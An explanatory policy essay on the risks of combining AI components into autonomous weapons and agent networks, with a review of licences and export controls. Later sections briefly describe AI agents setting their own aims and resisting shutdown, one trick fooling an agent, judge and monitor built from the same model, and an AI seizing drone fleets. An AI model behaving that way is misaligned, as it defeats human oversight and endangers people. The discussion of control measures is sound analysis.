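The method also guards against treating a component's record elsewhere as proof of safety. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. In the airliner it worked differently in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for more than a year. An integrator who puts well-tested car software into a military vehicle can easily make the same weak argument.

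Hazard analysis has limits too. It can cover only the dangers analysts think of, and it depends on information suppliers may refuse to share. It does not produce a failure rate, so a commander cannot use it to decide whether a weapon is accurate enough. Kroll and colleagues also stress that in many famous disasters, people inside the organisations knew about the danger and their managers did not act on it.

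### Retesting after every update

An integrator therefore has to test the finished system as well as analyse it, and separate updates make this time-consuming. If five suppliers each release a new version every month, and each update requires a week-long full test, a year's 60 updates need 60 weeks of testing. If four versions of each supplier's component are in use at once, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. The US Air Force's two uncrewed jets and six software suppliers allow 12 pairings, even without counting different versions.

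Contracts can reduce the amount of retesting. If a new detector still meets the old detector's guarantees, the planner's assumptions still hold, and in principle only the detector needs testing. *CUBICS* (2026) applies this idea to machine-learning components by giving each one separate guarantees for different situations. One component's guarantees feed into the next one's assumptions, so engineers don't have to maintain a single statistical model of the whole vehicle.

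The saving depends on the contracts covering everything the programs rely on, and a program can come to rely on something that nobody wrote down. For example, a new detector might be more accurate on average but change its labels more often. It would score better in its own tests, but it would have made the predictions worse in Uber's 2018 software.

The safest policy is to freeze every component at a tested version and update them all together. A delivery company can do that for months at a time if no supplier has to fix an urgent security flaw. It is much harder for an army whose enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage, so the army will probably send some combinations to the front that nobody has tested as a whole.

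## How much harm combined systems could do

A combined system that fails on the front line may kill a few people in the wrong vehicle. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to attack a great many times or have such a wide range of abilities that nobody could contain it. Spera's model does not capture the danger of a great many attacks, because it treats a capability as either present or absent and so represents one autonomous drone and a million of them as the same point, f.

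Russell has argued for years that the main danger comes from the number of systems. Other researchers think very broad abilities could emerge from many specialised AI systems working together.

### Attacks without operators

Russell argues that a weapon that carries no soldier can be much smaller than a tank or a helicopter, and can be mass-produced cheaply. The software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, any number can attack at once. The software can also select people by type. Russell's examples are all males in a city aged 12 to 60, or all members of an ethnic or religious group.

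Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, compared autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a huge number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting those soldiers takes almost a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. Russell later told the journalist Danny Fortson that someone could launch them by the million "even if there's only two guys in a truck".

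The central step is easy to write down:

attacks at once = min(weapons, operators × weapons each operator can control)

An army with 100,000 drones and 500 pilots, each flying one drone, can make 500 attacks at once. If the drones could fly themselves, it could make 100,000. A group with 20 drones and 20 pilots could make no more attacks at once than it already can. So autonomy matters most to those who have far more weapons than people to operate them.

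Autonomy means that a shortage of operators no longer limits an attack, but production, explosives, transport and defences still can. Russell and three colleagues therefore overstated the danger when they called mass destruction "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" in a 2018 reply to a critic, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces in part.

### Who could get enough of them

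Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind its policy on autonomous weapons, criticised *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film Russell had helped make in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by Scharre's research institute, CNAS, calls the film "very much science fiction". Scharre accepted that the technology existed. According to Mind Matters (2018), he doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones for mass killing, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks.

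The difficulty of making enough drones for a mass attack is a weaker objection than it was. Ukraine alone built nearly two million drones in 2024, and *Drones* (2024) estimates that the war has made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper. But almost all of Ukraine's drones needed a pilot, and its forces bought them to hit soldiers and vehicles. The production figures show that industry could supply such an attack, but they are not evidence that any government wants to prepare one.

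Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks the danger is close but concedes that the great powers would gain little from drones designed for mass killing (Choussat, 2026). These powers already have nuclear weapons, and on a battlefield they want drones that can tell friend from enemy. Choussat expects more interest from weaker states, which could use the threat of a drone attack on a city to deter stronger ones.

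Explosives are harder for an armed group to obtain than software, which it can copy for free. Russell answers that a weapon meant to kill one person needs only a small charge. But a hundred thousand small charges still require a large quantity of explosive, which someone has to obtain without attracting attention.

Readers of Choussat's article raised further objections in a forum discussion, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*. They argued that terrorist groups have few skilled engineers, that a weapon like this needs repeated testing, which is hard to hide, and that intelligence services are good at catching plots that involve many people. They added that someone who wants to kill at random can drive a truck into a crowd. Choussat replied that a truck can't threaten a large part of a city, and that groups would not have to build the drones themselves. Once armies mass-produce them,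 a sponsor can pass them on, much as the Houthis in Yemen now launch Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones.

State supply seems a much more likely route than a secret workshop, and it makes the outcome depend heavily on what governments produce. An interviewee in Crowder (2017) compared this to chemical weapons, which are not complicated to make. The treaty against them has helped mainly by keeping large quantities off the market.

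In early 2018, attackers sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected more attacks like these, and expected them to become larger and more autonomous, but thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved to be called mass destruction. No such group is publicly known to have reached it since.

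### Whether defences would hold

Choussat writes that radio jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, but that it does little against a drone that needs neither a pilot nor GPS. Jamming may even speed up the change to such drones. Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that jamming gives armies a reason to want more autonomy.

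That leaves physical defences: guns, interceptor drones, nets, and weapons that disable electronics with microwaves or an electromagnetic pulse. These stop many drones. Choussat puts the share that never reach their targets at 75% for some types, without giving a source. If a quarter get through, 1,000 drones produce 250 hits and 100,000 produce 25,000. To limit the larger attack to 250 hits, the defenders would have to stop 99.75% of the drones. They would probably stop a smaller share than before, because interceptors run out. However, the 75% figure describes drones that mostly had human pilots, and autonomous ones might miss more often.

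Drones are also harder to stop in a city than at a base or along a stretch of road, because the attacker can choose any part of the city, buildings block the defenders' view, and a missed shot may hit a resident. The forum's sceptics reply that large shipments and aircraft are easier to find than single drones, and that losing one would cost a group millions of dollars. Both sides are extrapolating, because experience of drone defence comes mostly from front lines, bases and long-range attacks. There is no public evidence of how a city would cope with thousands of small autonomous drones at once.

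### How good the software has to be

Self-driving cars must be extremely reliable. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell calculated that a taxi driver working eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel, and a good one has no serious accident in that time. A system that failed once every million seconds would crash about once a month on that schedule.

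Russell thinks a weapon needs far less. One that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, and an attacker who wants better odds can send three. If their failures are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

But three copies of the same program, given the same confusing scene, may well fail together. Armies are also more demanding than Russell suggests, since a drone that picks the wrong target may hit its own side.

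An attacker who does not care who dies can ignore that problem, and Choussat's argument depends on this. Detecting a person is easier than identifying an enemy soldier, so the weapon that is worst for civilians is also the easiest to program. But this attacker gives up the selectivity that made these weapons look attractive in Russell's account. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a city, and software recognises 90% of its members but also picks out 10% of everyone else. Half the people it selected would not belong to the group. Religion and ethnicity are often not visible, so real software could be much less accurate.

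Experts also disagree about whether to call small autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist quoted in University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, doubts that the two are on a par. Kallenborn thinks traditional weapons of mass destruction are marked by great harm and a lack of control over who suffers it. Russell and Choussat worry partly because drones would give an attacker more control than gas or disease. The label matters for treaties, but much less for how many people the weapons could kill.

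### Mistakes that spread

A mass attack could also happen by accident. Kallenborn considers a careful army with 10,000 drones, of which one in 1,000 makes a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the army makes about ten wrong attacks. But drones in a swarm share information, so if one mislabels a bus as a troop carrier and passes the label on, all 10,000 may act on it.

Russell fears a similar problem between states. One country's weapons could misread a neighbour's activity and respond with force. The neighbour's weapons would then correctly detect an attack, and the exchange could escalate before people could stop it. The two arsenals would in effect be a combined system that no integrator designed. Nobody could test it beforehand, because neither side would lend its software to the other. Russell adds that weapons that fight one another have to be hard to predict, since a predictable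 one loses. An integrator therefore cannot remove the uncertainty without making the weapon less effective.

### General ability from many specialists

The second route to catastrophe, which does not require weapons, involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI would be a single system, which its developer could test before release.

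Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a different picture. Companies would build many AI services, each for a limited task, and general intelligence would be a property of the whole collection. The main technical problem is to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that similar things lie close together. A task with vector q goes to the service whose vector kᵢ gives the highest value of

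cos(q, kᵢ) = (q · kᵢ) / (‖q‖ ‖kᵢ‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If no service is close enough to the task, the task goes to a service that develops new ones. The collection can therefore extend itself, and since AI research is also a set of tasks, it can speed up its own improvement.

Drexler regarded this mostly as good news. A translation service needs deep knowledge of the world but does not need to pursue goals in it. Developers can limit each service to a bounded task, test it before release, and use competing systems to check one another's work. Drexler thought the harder question was how people would choose to use the services, and warned that the services could help bad actors. Linked services might also begin to behave like a single agent with goals nobody intended, but Drexler left that possibility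 for further study.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "patchwork AGI" for a network of individually limited agents that together reach general ability. Their example is a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

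Common protocols let agents built by different companies find and hire one another, which can save money because a cheap specialist is often good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of such agents could gain general ability gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. People could also be part of the network, doing physical jobs without setting its aims. Because no developer would have set out to build the combined system, it might go unnoticed at first.

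### What the DeepMind researchers recommend

One proposal has four layers of protection. The first is a controlled market for agents, separated from the open internet and critical infrastructure, with monitored channels in and out. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and might have to deposit money that it loses if it misbehaves. Trading would automatically slow or stop if activity rose abnormally fast. The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to shut it down. In the third, independent overseers would watch for groups of agents that work together persistently and suddenly solve harder problems. The fourth is liability rules, insurance and international standards.

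The third layer deals most directly with combinations. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise identifies a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the system, and calls for monitoring that could detect AGI in either form. This monitoring would measure what groups of agents can do, so it might catch a dangerous combination that nobody had listed.

The market is harder to imagine in practice. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sorts such markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily money and information cross their boundaries. At one extreme, agents take part in the ordinary human economy, which is where things are heading by default. Tomašev and colleagues admit that agents are valuable because they affect the real world, so every useful channel out of the market weakens its separation from the human economy. They also accept that human reviewers could be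 overwhelmed and that much of the scheme does not exist yet.

### How the idea stands now that single models do so much

Drexler's book appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. About four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex.

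Cost helps to explain why many specialist models are now adapted versions of a few general models. Suppose a specialist costs 100 units to train from scratch, while a general model costs 1,000 and each adaptation of it costs 1. The general model is then cheaper overall if there are at least eleven tasks, although specialists are often cheaper to run.

The DeepMind paper also became outdated quickly. It described most models as unable to complete software tasks that take people three hours, but the best public models can now complete much longer ones. A single model with a search tool and a way to run code can now write the financial report, so the report is no longer an example of something only a group can do.

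General ability is therefore less likely than it once was to appear first in a network of narrow systems. But a group of systems can still do things that none of its members can, and tests of the members may not reveal this. The same is true of groups of highly capable models, whose combined abilities start from a higher level.

Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may coordinate more easily. The copies may also share flaws, which would weaken a plan whose four layers work best when their failures are unrelated. If versions of the same model act as agent, judge and monitor, one trick may get past all three. Governance might become easier in one respect, because a few companies supply many of the agents and could withdraw any that aren't built on open-weight models.

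### Which harms are closest

Some of these harms have already happened on a small scale, as in the crashes and drone strikes described in earlier sections. Russell cites another example from a 2021 UN report on Libya, which described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, though "remotely" leaves some doubt about whether an operator was involved.

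To carry out a large, indiscriminate attack, a state with a drone industry would mainly need to increase production. Choussat says the only obstacle is "integration". This understates the work, much as Russell's "just" did, but a state could do it if it wanted to. A small group currently could not, unless a state supplied the weapons. This kind of attack is the most worrying case because it depends more on a government's decision than on a scientific advance.

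Other harms would require abilities that nobody has publicly demonstrated. Drones would have to reliably pick out members of a particular group in a crowded city, or a network of AI agents would have to set its own aims, gather resources and resist attempts to stop it. In the Carnegie Council interview, Russell separated the fear of uncontrollable AI from the fear of cheap weapons, but said that an AI system without a body could take over a fleet of autonomous weapons that people had already built.

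## Licences and export controls on components

One way to prevent a dangerous combination is to deny the integrator a component it needs. Developers try to do this with usage policies, licences and refusals to sell, and governments do it with export controls. These measures can work before anyone has built the combined system. But they also restrict people who want the component for harmless reasons, and they achieve little if the integrator can copy the component or buy a substitute.

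### Terms that developers set

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can publish a *usage policy*, a list of things its customers may not do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones. Customers accept the policy when they open an account, and OpenAI can check their requests for violations and close an account without going to court. But a customer who wants help connecting a camera program to a motor controller doesn't have to mention that the motor aims a gun. Governments often negotiate separate terms, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such terms.

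A *licence* permits other people to copy and use a developer's software, sometimes on conditions. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models forbids military use and requires anyone who redistributes the models to include the licence terms. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute had little prospect of success. Within days Meta announced an exception to the ban for US national security agencies and their contractors.

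DeepSeek's licence for V3, a model released in December 2024, forbade military use. A month later, the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The later V4-Pro has the same licence, according to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. A defence company could therefore build V4-Pro into a weapon without breaching DeepSeek's licence.

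The Apache licence, which covers the open-source driving software Autoware, also permits any use. If the licence banned military use, the software would no longer meet the most widely accepted definition of open source, which excludes licences that forbid particular fields of use. Companies might also avoid the software, since their lawyers would have to check each new product against the ban.

A manufacturer can also refuse to sell to some buyers, but it usually can't control what its other customers do with the goods. After DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, both armies continued to get its drones from resellers.

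| Private control | Who enforces it | Main remedy | How a determined user avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy for a hosted model | The developer | Block requests or close the account | Hide the purpose or switch to another model |
| Licence for downloaded software | The copyright owner, through a court | Damages or an order to stop | Use it secretly, or where the court has no power |
| Refusal to sell | The seller and its distributors | End supply | Buy from a reseller |

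### Why enforcement weakens after a download

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers. Users who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer neither receives their requests nor can stop them. If the developer later adds a ban to its licence, the ban applies to new versions, and users can keep using the old version under the old terms.

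Evidence is also harder to get. To show that a drone contains a particular model, somebody would have to capture the drone, extract the software and trace it back to the original model, which may have been retrained several times. The model's owner would then need a defendant who has assets and is within a court's jurisdiction.

A closed model can be just as hard to supervise if the customer runs it, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

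Licences have hardly any effect on an armed group, but they influence companies that worry about lawsuits. A large carmaker or defence contractor has lawyers who check the terms of every program it uses, and it can lose customers if it ignores those terms. Such companies have much of the money and skill needed to build reliable combined systems, so licences still have some effect even if only law-abiding integrators obey them.

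### How an export rule decides whether a part is covered

Export controls have the force of criminal law behind them. The American rules are a useful example because they reach far beyond American territory. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most other goods, software and technology. An exporter goes through roughly these steps:

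1. **Check the US Munitions List.** It includes weapons, targeting equipment and the software directly related to them. Exporting a listed item to almost any country requires State Department approval.
2. **Check whether the software is public.** The Commerce rules do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain and pass on, apart from some encryption software.
3. **Check the Commerce Control List.** Each entry defines an item by its technical characteristics, and the destination then determines whether the exporter needs a licence. Items under the Commerce rules that match no entry belong to a residual class called EAR99, which can go to most buyers without one.
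4. **Check the buyer and the use.** Even an EAR99 item needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk. The same is true if the exporter knows that the item is for certain missile, drone or military uses in particular countries.
5. **Check foreign-made products.** The rules can apply to a product made abroad if it contains enough controlled American content, or if its maker used certain American technology or equipment.

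Entries on the control list can be very narrow. In January 2020 BIS began to require licences for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images and similar data, but only if the software met four criteria. One criterion was a graphical interface for picking out examples, so the entry did not cover a program that did the same job from typed commands.

Rules about buyers need less technical detail, but they depend on knowing who the buyer is. China uses them too, and in June 2026 it added ten American companies to its export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). They included the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, and Oshkosh Defense, which builds the uncrewed missile launcher that runs Forterra's driving software.

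A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations in total, as the trade lawyer Cui explains in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Two listed shareholders with stakes of 30% and 20% would therefore trigger the rule. In November, the US government suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

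### The exemption for published software

Most of the relevant rules exempt public software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods, and the European Union's dual-use regulation both cover some software. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Brussels research institute Centre for Future Generations, notes that they exclude software that is "generally available to the public".

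There are good reasons for this. Scientists need to share their work across borders, and a government cannot recall a program that thousands of people have copied. The United States also has a constitutional problem, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether the amendment protects model weights, which nobody can read as text.

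The exemption lets a developer remove software from the controls by publishing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing their training used. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to one customer in some countries, but not to post them online. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

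### One perception program under these rules

Suppose an American company writes a perception program for driverless cars. It takes camera and lidar data and returns a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The company did not design it for a weapon, so it is not on the Munitions List, and an ordinary program of this kind probably wouldn't match any entry on the Commerce list either. Whether the company needs an export licence then depends on how it distributes the program and who receives it.

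| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company sells it privately to a Japanese carmaker | No licence needed |
| The company sells it privately to a firm on the Entity List | Licence needed |
| The company publishes it, and the same firm downloads it | No licence needed |
| A foreign carmaker puts it in cars for export to most countries | No licence needed |
| An engineer adapts it to aim a gun | State Department approval needed for almost any destination |
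| A foreign company builds the adapted version into a gun turret | The whole turret needs approval for resale |

The program can be identical in the first four rows. If it finds pedestrians well enough to help a weapon find people, it does so whether the Entity List firm bought or downloaded it, but export law treats the purchase and the download differently.

The fifth row depends on whether the new version is "specially designed" for a military item. American rules generally exclude software that a company developed from the start for both military and ordinary products, provided it kept records to prove it. That exclusion makes sense for screws and cables, but it gives a company making perception software a legal reason to plan for both markets from the start, because the same program can then go into a delivery van and a military truck without being classed as a weapons part.

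People who help to install the published program can still face legal trouble, because the arms rules also restrict sharing the skill of integration. Americans need approval to help foreigners design, build or use a weapon, even if they rely only on public information. An engineer in Texas could therefore break the law by showing a foreign company, without approval, how to connect the program to its gun turret, even though downloading the program was legal.

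### Small shares and controlled parts

The fourth row of the table depends on the *de minimis* threshold, the share of American content below which the United States does not claim control over a foreign product. The Commerce rules normally apply if

value of controlled US content / value of the foreign product > 0.25

The threshold falls to 0.10 for a few countries under US embargo, such as Iran, and to zero for some items, including certain military parts going to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Content is "controlled" if it would itself need a licence for the destination. The perception program needs no licence for most countries, so for those it adds nothing to the top of the fraction, even if it accounts for half the car's value.

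Suppose a foreign company makes a $1,000 camera unit containing $300 of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 30% of the price, so the Commerce rules apply. If another company builds the unit into a $4,000 drone, the share falls to 7.5%, which is under both percentage thresholds. The camera is unchanged, and the drone might be useless without it. Because the test is based on price, the Commerce rules become less likely to cover a product as an integrator adds value to it.

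The arms rules have no such threshold. If one of those American parts is on the Munitions List, exporting or reselling the drone requires State Department approval, even if the part costs a dollar. Lawyers call this the "see-through" rule, because the US government looks through the finished product to the part inside. The rule suits the problem of combinations much better than a threshold does, since a part's importance to a weapon has little to do with its price. But it drives customers away. In the 2000s, European companies marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts on the Munitions List, so they could sell and launch them without US approval.

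China tried a similar approach in October 2025, when it announced rare-earth controls that extended to some products made outside China with controlled Chinese materials or technology. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares this to the American de minimis rule. In November, China suspended the controls for a year under the same truce.

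### Evidence on evasion

Nvidia says its small Jetson Orin computers "are not available in Russia" and that it will cut off any distributor that breaks American export controls. It told Tom's Hardware this for *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, an article about a Ukrainian general's report that an upgraded Russian Shahed contained one. Investigators had already found the same kind of module in the V2U.

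Nvidia's statement can be true of its own sales without showing where its modules end up. A distributor may sell a module to a circuit-board maker, which sells a board containing it to a retailer, which sells the board to a trading firm that ships it to Russia. Nvidia can punish only the distributor, which may have obeyed every rule.

The quantities are also small. At the reported launch rate of 30 to 50 V2Us a day, Russia would need 900 to 1,500 computers a month. If customs officers seized a fifth of all shipments, it would have to order 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, or about 1,125 to 1,875 a month. Higher prices would not be much of an obstacle either. If smuggling tripled the price of a $250 computer in a drone whose other parts cost $5,000, the drone would cost less than 10% more.

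The chips used to train large models should be easier to control, because a developer needs thousands of them. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. But Reuters found that Chinese military institutions still use restricted Nvidia hardware, including the A100 chip, according to The Decoder. The A100 is mentioned in 35 patent filings. Patent filings don't record purchases, and the institutions could have bought some of the chips before the ban. The filings are therefore stronger evidence that existing chips stay in use after a ban than that the army is buying new ones illegally.

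Chinese companies may also have obtained chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to TBS's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*, the Commerce Department has issued guidance to close that route for future purchases, but existing data centres can keep operating, and experts still worry about front companies. CFG notes that developers can also rent chips remotely from cloud companies.

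Even so, the chip controls seem to have had some effect. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them. The controls delay the training of the most capable models but have much less effect on drones, since an army can train a small detector on modest hardware and run it on a single cheap computer.

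### China's proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The commerce ministry said the aims included preventing the misuse of AI, for example to write malicious software. The proposal would ban the export of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026).

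Rong reports that a large model would face a restriction if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in performance. The abandoned American rule also used the figure of 10²⁶ calculations.

The conditions for agents are more unusual because several cover software that can do some of the work of combining components, while most component controls cover only the components themselves. The draft would restrict technology for coordinating at least 60 agents at once, if they finish within twice the time a single agent takes and agree at least 85% of the time. It would also restrict technology that lets an agent use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time. A model that coordinates a large, mixed fleet of agents might need abilities like these.

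The exemptions leave large gaps, though. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls. Rong concludes that the rules would not really restrict V4-Pro, which would otherwise be controlled because of its ranking, or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which would otherwise be controlled because of their size. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of more than two trillion parameters, would get no such exemption. Companies that want to publish a restricted model would get simplified licensing, so the draft would hardly slow the release of new open-weight models either.

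Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through a website, an app or a programming interface. A foreign integrator could therefore connect its drones to a restricted Chinese model without having the weights, although the developer could still monitor the requests and close the account. The controls would not apply to products that companies make with a listed technology, according to the ministry's answers in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). This is nearly the opposite of the American see-through rule.

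The proposal also aims to keep valuable companies Chinese. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the commerce ministry's announcement (2026) requires companies to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, or before control of them passes to a foreign owner. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese models less popular abroad.

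### The ban on Chinese and Russian driving software

The United States also controls imports of driving software. The BIS rule *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bars carmakers from importing or selling connected cars that contain certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule covers automated driving software and the systems through which a car communicates with the outside world. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the ban on communications hardware with model year 2030.

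Unlike an export control, which keeps a useful component from a dangerous integrator, this rule keeps ordinary integrators from using a component that may itself be dangerous. BIS worries that the Chinese or Russian government could force a supplier to hand over data from American cars or to let the government manipulate the cars remotely. The harm would still come from a combination, because driving software can move a car only when it is connected to the brakes and steering, and a foreign government can reach the software only through a communications link.

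BIS first considered six systems, including battery management and driver assistance, but narrowed the rule after companies complained that it was too broad. The rule does not cover lidar, radar or cameras as communications equipment, and it excludes open-source software unless a company has modified it and kept the changes private. According to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*, the rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it does not cover heavy trucks, which could do far more damage in a crash.

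The rule traces software more ambitiously than any of the ordinary export rules. At least 60 days before the first sale or import of a model year, the carmaker must certify that the car contains no prohibited software. It must have documents identifying the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the covered software, and BIS can ask for them. A false declaration can bring criminal penalties. This puts the burden on the company that assembles the car, which is better placed than a customs officer to demand records from its suppliers.

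Compliance has been difficult even for companies with large legal departments. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Ford had to ask for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus. The car's software is written in the United States and installed in China. Suppliers with teams in several countries had asked whether the ban would apply to "a single line of code". The tyre maker Pirelli worried that the ban could affect one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder.

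The decisions are also hard to predict, because the Commerce Department does not publish them. Volvo Cars, which the Chinese company Geely controls, said in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation. A month later the government barred Polestar, another Geely company, from selling new cars from model year 2027, as Brown reports in *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026). The government may have had good reasons for treating the two companies differently, but other carmakers cannot learn from those reasons.

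Congress may go further. On 3 December 2026 four lawmakers announced a deal on a bill to ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill by the next day (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026). The sponsors talk as much about jobs and Chinese subsidies as about security, so the bill's scope may be a poor guide to which components are dangerous.

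### Which components are worth controlling

A function is a better target for restriction when few suppliers can provide it, inspectors can trace the product, and most civilians can do without it. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Component | Scarcity | Traceability | Cost of control to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training chips | High, with few makers | Moderate, since clusters are large but chips can be smuggled or rented | Moderate, mainly to AI companies and universities |
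| Small computers for drones and robots | Low | Poor after the first sale | High |
| Closed model weights | High for the best models | Good while the developer runs them | Low if customers can still use the model remotely |
| Open model weights | None once people have copies | Very poor | High |
| Driving data | Moderate | Poor once copied | High |
| Labelled combat footage | High | Fair inside a protected system, poor once copied | Low |
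| Integration skill | Moderate, and falling | Poor, except in formal contracts | High for general training, low for help with weapons |

Most discussions of AI policy treat chips as a good target for controls because they are physical objects. CFG argues that data, algorithms and models are effortless to share, while computing hardware is easier to trace and manage. This is true of the large clusters that train the most capable models, but it is a weak argument for controlling the computer in a drone, which is cheap, small and useful to any robotics student.

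Even for large chips, CFG thinks controlling every one would be excessive, since several American universities have 100 to 300 of them for research. It would prefer chips that can report their location and that an authority can switch off remotely if someone misuses them. That could allow freer trade in chips, but existing chips lacked these features when CFG wrote, and hackers would target the remote switch.

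Combat footage deserves more attention than it gets, because armed groups cannot easily produce it and few civilians need it. An army can also let others train models on the footage without handing it over, as Ukraine does with its protected training system. The weakness is that an insider or a hacker could copy the trained detector, a small file that contains much of what the detector learned from the footage.

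Integration skill is the hardest component to count. Engineers take it with them when they change jobs, as happened when Manus moved staff from China to Singapore, and AI models can now supply some of it. A government can still forbid its citizens to help a foreign weapons programme. The American rule on assistance does this without restricting people who teach robotics.

### Whether component controls are worth the cost

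Component controls can slow an integrator even when they can't stop it. A smuggler charges more, delivers late and offers no technical support, and an army that depends on smuggled parts may have to redesign its drone whenever one runs out. A few years' delay in acquiring a powerful capability gives other countries time to build defences or negotiate a treaty. The controls also create paperwork that investigators can follow, and they give developers a legal reason to refuse weapons makers they don't want to supply.

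However, the controls often have the most effect on the people who obey them. Ford can apply for a licence and wait for the answer, while a trading firm that ships Jetsons to Russia doesn't apply for one. A ban can also encourage new suppliers, as China's ban on drone components did in Ukraine. A numerical limit on computing or parameters becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models.

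The case for control is strongest for the best closed weights, large training clusters, combat data and hands-on help with weapons. It is much weaker for car perception software, small computers and anything already public, the parts found most often in cheap autonomous drones. The American computer in the V2U drone is the best public evidence against relying on controls for these parts.

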